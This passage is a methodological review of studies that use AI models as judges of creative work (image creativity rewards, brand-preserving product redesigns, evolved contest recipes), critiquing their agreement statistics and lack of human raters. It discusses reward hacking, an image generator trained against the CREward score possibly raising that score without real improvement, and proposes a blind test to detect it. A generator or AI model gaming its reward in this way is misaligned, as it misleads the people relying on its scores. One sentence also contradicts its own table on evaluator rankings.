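1. Before collecting any data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice.
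2. They test whether they can rule out that the judge is worse than an expert by more than the margin.
3. They test whether they can rule out that it is better by more than the margin.
4. They call the two equivalent only if they can rule out both.

With the usual 5 percent level for each test, this is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

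Grok's 88.5 percent is 1.5 points below the 90 percent expected of a fourth reviewer. With 78 cases, and treating the reviewer's expected 90 percent as exact, the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 4 points. This establishes that Grok is equivalent to a fourth reviewer within ten points, but not within five. Even if there were no true difference, a study would need about 310 cases for an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence within five points.

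The result also depends on what the test compares. Suppose an expert scores four designs 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a judge scores them 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both average 5, so with enough designs scored this way, the judge would pass an equivalence test on average scores despite ranking the designs backwards. The alternative annotator test avoids this by comparing levels of agreement, but it checks only that the judge isn't worse than a human annotator. For a search, the test would also have to cover elites.

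### Where professionals disagree

Matching an expert means less when experts disagree. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had 28 creative professionals compare AI-generated web pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos in blind tests. The professionals also rated the outputs from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the prompt, how usable they were and how they looked. They agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. One reviewer compared an advertising image to luxury fashion photography, while another thought it looked cheap.

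Agreement also changed with the stage of the work. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when raters' rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical.

| Stage | Advertising images | Landing pages |
|---|---|---|
| First ideas | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Mockup | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Refinement | 0.55 | 0.33 |

For advertising images, reviewers increasingly commented on things like typography, which are fairly easy to agree on. For landing pages, all the models were producing acceptable work by the last stage, so reviewers relied on personal preference. The late stages of a search are more like the landing-page case, since the designs with obvious faults have already been discarded.

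The paper also reports Krippendorff's alpha separately for each model's outputs, which is closer to what happens in a search. The median of the 60 values is about 0.14, and 37 are below 0.2, the level under which Omar and colleagues advise against testing a judge at all. Each value comes from a few prompts and about five reviewers, so the individual figures are unreliable, but agreement was clearly low overall.

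Hopkins and colleagues argue that disagreement among the professionals is mostly taste, and that averaging it away discards useful information. Low agreement alone can't prove this, because careless ratings would also lower agreement. Having the same professionals rate the same outputs again would help, since differences in taste should persist more than careless errors.

*TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system that designs a beam and a phone stand to meet one designer's request for a structure that branches like a tree. The system uses topology optimization, a method for deciding where to put material so that an object is strong. One model scores each result from 1 to 5 on that request, and another changes the settings in response. For each object, six of ten runs produced at least one design that met the request. People can check whether a structure branches more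 easily than whether it is beautiful, but a phone stand that branches as requested could still disappoint the designer.

### A creativity score that guided an image generator

*CREward* (Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for creative images of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases. The model scores an object's geometry, material and texture, as well as its overall creativity. Five people with at least four years of design training compared pairs of images, and then two vision-language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, made the same comparisons. Gemini agreed with the designers more often, but the researchers chose Gemma to label 5,000 new pairs because it is an open model and cheaper to run at scale. The reward model learned only from Gemma's labels.

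The table shows the Spearman correlation between each of the three models and the designers' averaged results. The second column is calculated from the first, with the same formula as for the fourth rater in the study by Morabito and colleagues.

| Kind of creativity | Designers with each other | Expected for a sixth designer | Gemini | Gemma | CREward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
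| Material | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Texture | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Han and colleagues compare the models with the first column and conclude that the models sometimes exceed human agreement. The second column is the fairer standard, and by it Gemini is about as good as a sixth designer on geometry and material and better on texture. CREward is also better on texture but clearly worse on geometry and overall creativity.

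These figures probably overstate how well the models rank creative images. For each object, Han and colleagues picked 20 images of varied creativity and added five deliberately ordinary ones. If a model and the designers all ranked the ordinary images last but ordered the other 20 independently of each other, their correlation would average 0.48. If both rank the ordinary images last, CREward's 0.61 for overall creativity implies a correlation of only about 0.25 among the other 20.

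Han and colleagues then used CREward to retrain an image generator. Since CREward is a neural network that takes an image as input, a program can calculate how each small change to the image would affect the score and adjust the generator accordingly. This is more direct than choosing among finished images, and it can find changes that raise the score without any visible improvement. The training minimizes

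loss = −(CREward score) + 0.1 × (error in the generator's original task)

where the second term discourages the generator from losing its ability to make normal images.

Han and colleagues scored the guided images with CREward itself and had Gemma compare them with the originals, but no people rated them. For texture, Gemma nearly always judged the guided image more creative. But CREward was trained on Gemma's choices, so this result would be likely whether or not designers agreed. For geometry, simply asking the generator for a creative shape produced better results than the training did.

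A professional industrial designer based a handbag and a vase on images that CREward had ranked highly. The images were selected from a large pool rather than generated with CREward's guidance. There was no random selection for comparison, so we can't tell whether CREward's ranking helped.

Han and colleagues warn that CREward favors novelty over value and may give high scores to images that make little sense as objects. They generated images at three strengths of guidance, so this would be easy to test. Designers could compare the original with all three versions without knowing which was which. If their preference fell as CREward's score rose, that would be good evidence of reward hacking.

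### Product designs checked by more models

Onishi, Makino and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Product Design under Brand Image Constraints*, also evaluated their results without human raters. Their system redesigns existing products, such as a Toyota Prius or a Coca-Cola bottle, while trying to keep the brand recognizable. GPT-5-mini criticizes each image and revises the prompt over 15 rounds, and the system keeps the image with the best score. A different company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then gives the final marks for novelty (*n*) and usefulness (*u*), from 1 to 5. The creativity score is their harmonic mean:

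creativity = 2*nu* / (*n* + *u*)

A design rated 5 for novelty and 1 for usefulness scores 1.67, whereas the simple average would be 3. In a separate test, Gemini tries to name the brand or product from the image.

The second measure revealed a problem that the first would not have shown. A version of the loop without information about the brand had the highest creativity score, 4.0, but its images became harder to recognize. On well-known character series such as Pokémon, recognition fell over the rounds. The full system scored 3.5 for creativity and kept the brands much more recognizable.

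Onishi and colleagues checked the creativity scores in two ways. They had a vision-language model compare images in pairs, and the methods with lower scores also won fewer comparisons. They then scored the images with two other automatic evaluators. The table gives each method's rank, with its score in brackets. IT-Blender and IP-Adapter blend the product with an unrelated image.

| Evaluator | Revision without brand information | Full system | IT-Blender | IP-Adapter | Plain prompt |
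|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 (4.0) | 2 (3.5) | 3 (3.1) | 4 (3.1) | 5 (2.3) |
| Prometheus-Vision | 1 (3.8) | 3 (3.7) | 2 (3.7) | 4 (3.6) | 5 (3.6) |
| ArtiMuse | 1 (63) | 2 (62) | 4 (60) | 5 (60) | 3 (62) |

According to the paper, all three evaluators ranked the full system second, but Prometheus-Vision ranked it third. Gemini scored the plain prompt far below every other method, while the other two evaluators scored the best and worst methods almost the same. All three ranked revision without brand information first. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to Gemini, but the evaluators could share a bias that human raters don't have.

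The researchers say they didn't use human raters because judgments of creativity and brand identity vary with a person's background, region and the fashions of the time, and because showing people redesigned trademarks could raise copyright concerns. They acknowledge that their protocol can't capture how consumers would perceive the designs. But variation between people is a weak reason to leave them out, since a brand's image consists of what customers recognize. Recognition would also be unusually easy to test on people, because each image has a correct answer. A model trained on millions of product photographs might recognize a car from a headlight that most buyers wouldn't notice.

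### Recipes that nobody tasted

In *Recipes for Creativity*, Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026) evolved recipes for the Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American cooking contest. They adapted FunSearch, a method originally used to search for solutions to mathematical problems. The program keeps several separate groups of recipes and shows a language model the best ones from a group as examples for the next recipe. A judge scores each recipe and the short personal story that accompanies it. The recipe is judged on taste, appearance, creativity and crowd appeal and counts for 70 percent of the score, and the story counts for 30 percent.

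Repeated search raised the judge's score for the best recipe from 4.00 to 4.71 out of 5. Four language models then rated the selected recipes on other criteria, and their creativity score stayed at about 4.1. Creativity scores for runs of 5, 15 and 30 rounds were between 3.8 and 3.9 and did not rise steadily.

The two scores measure different things, so this may not be reward hacking. Creativity is only one of the four recipe criteria in the search, so the recipes may have become more appealing without becoming more creative. The stories might explain most of the rise in the judge's score, because a two-point improvement in the story alone would add 0.6. The optimizer's curse could also explain some of the rise. To separate these explanations, Anderson and colleagues could have a fresh judge score the first and last recipes on the original criteria, with and without their stories.

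The choice of judge mattered more than the number of rounds. Recipes from searches guided by a smaller model scored 0.16 points higher on creativity than recipes from searches guided by a larger one. The larger model was also one of the four final evaluators, which should, if anything, have raised the scores of recipes from its own searches. But the size of the judge and the randomness of the writing model together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in creativity scores, and no person rated the evolved recipes, so it isn't clear that the smaller model is a better judge of creativity.

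The only comparison with human judgment used the contest's 2024 winner and 29 other entries chosen at random. Both judges ranked the winner near the top but not first. This is only mildly encouraging, because ranking the recipes at random would put the winner in the top five one time in six. The researchers had no human ranking of the other 29, so they couldn't calculate a correlation.

The search scores recipes partly on taste, which neither a language model nor a person can check by reading. One recipe from the 30-round search is for matcha whipped cream with parmesan folded in, served on crescent rolls with prosciutto and tomatoes cooked in yuzu juice. To find out whether the search improved the recipes, someone would have to cook some from the first and last rounds and have people taste them without knowing which were which.
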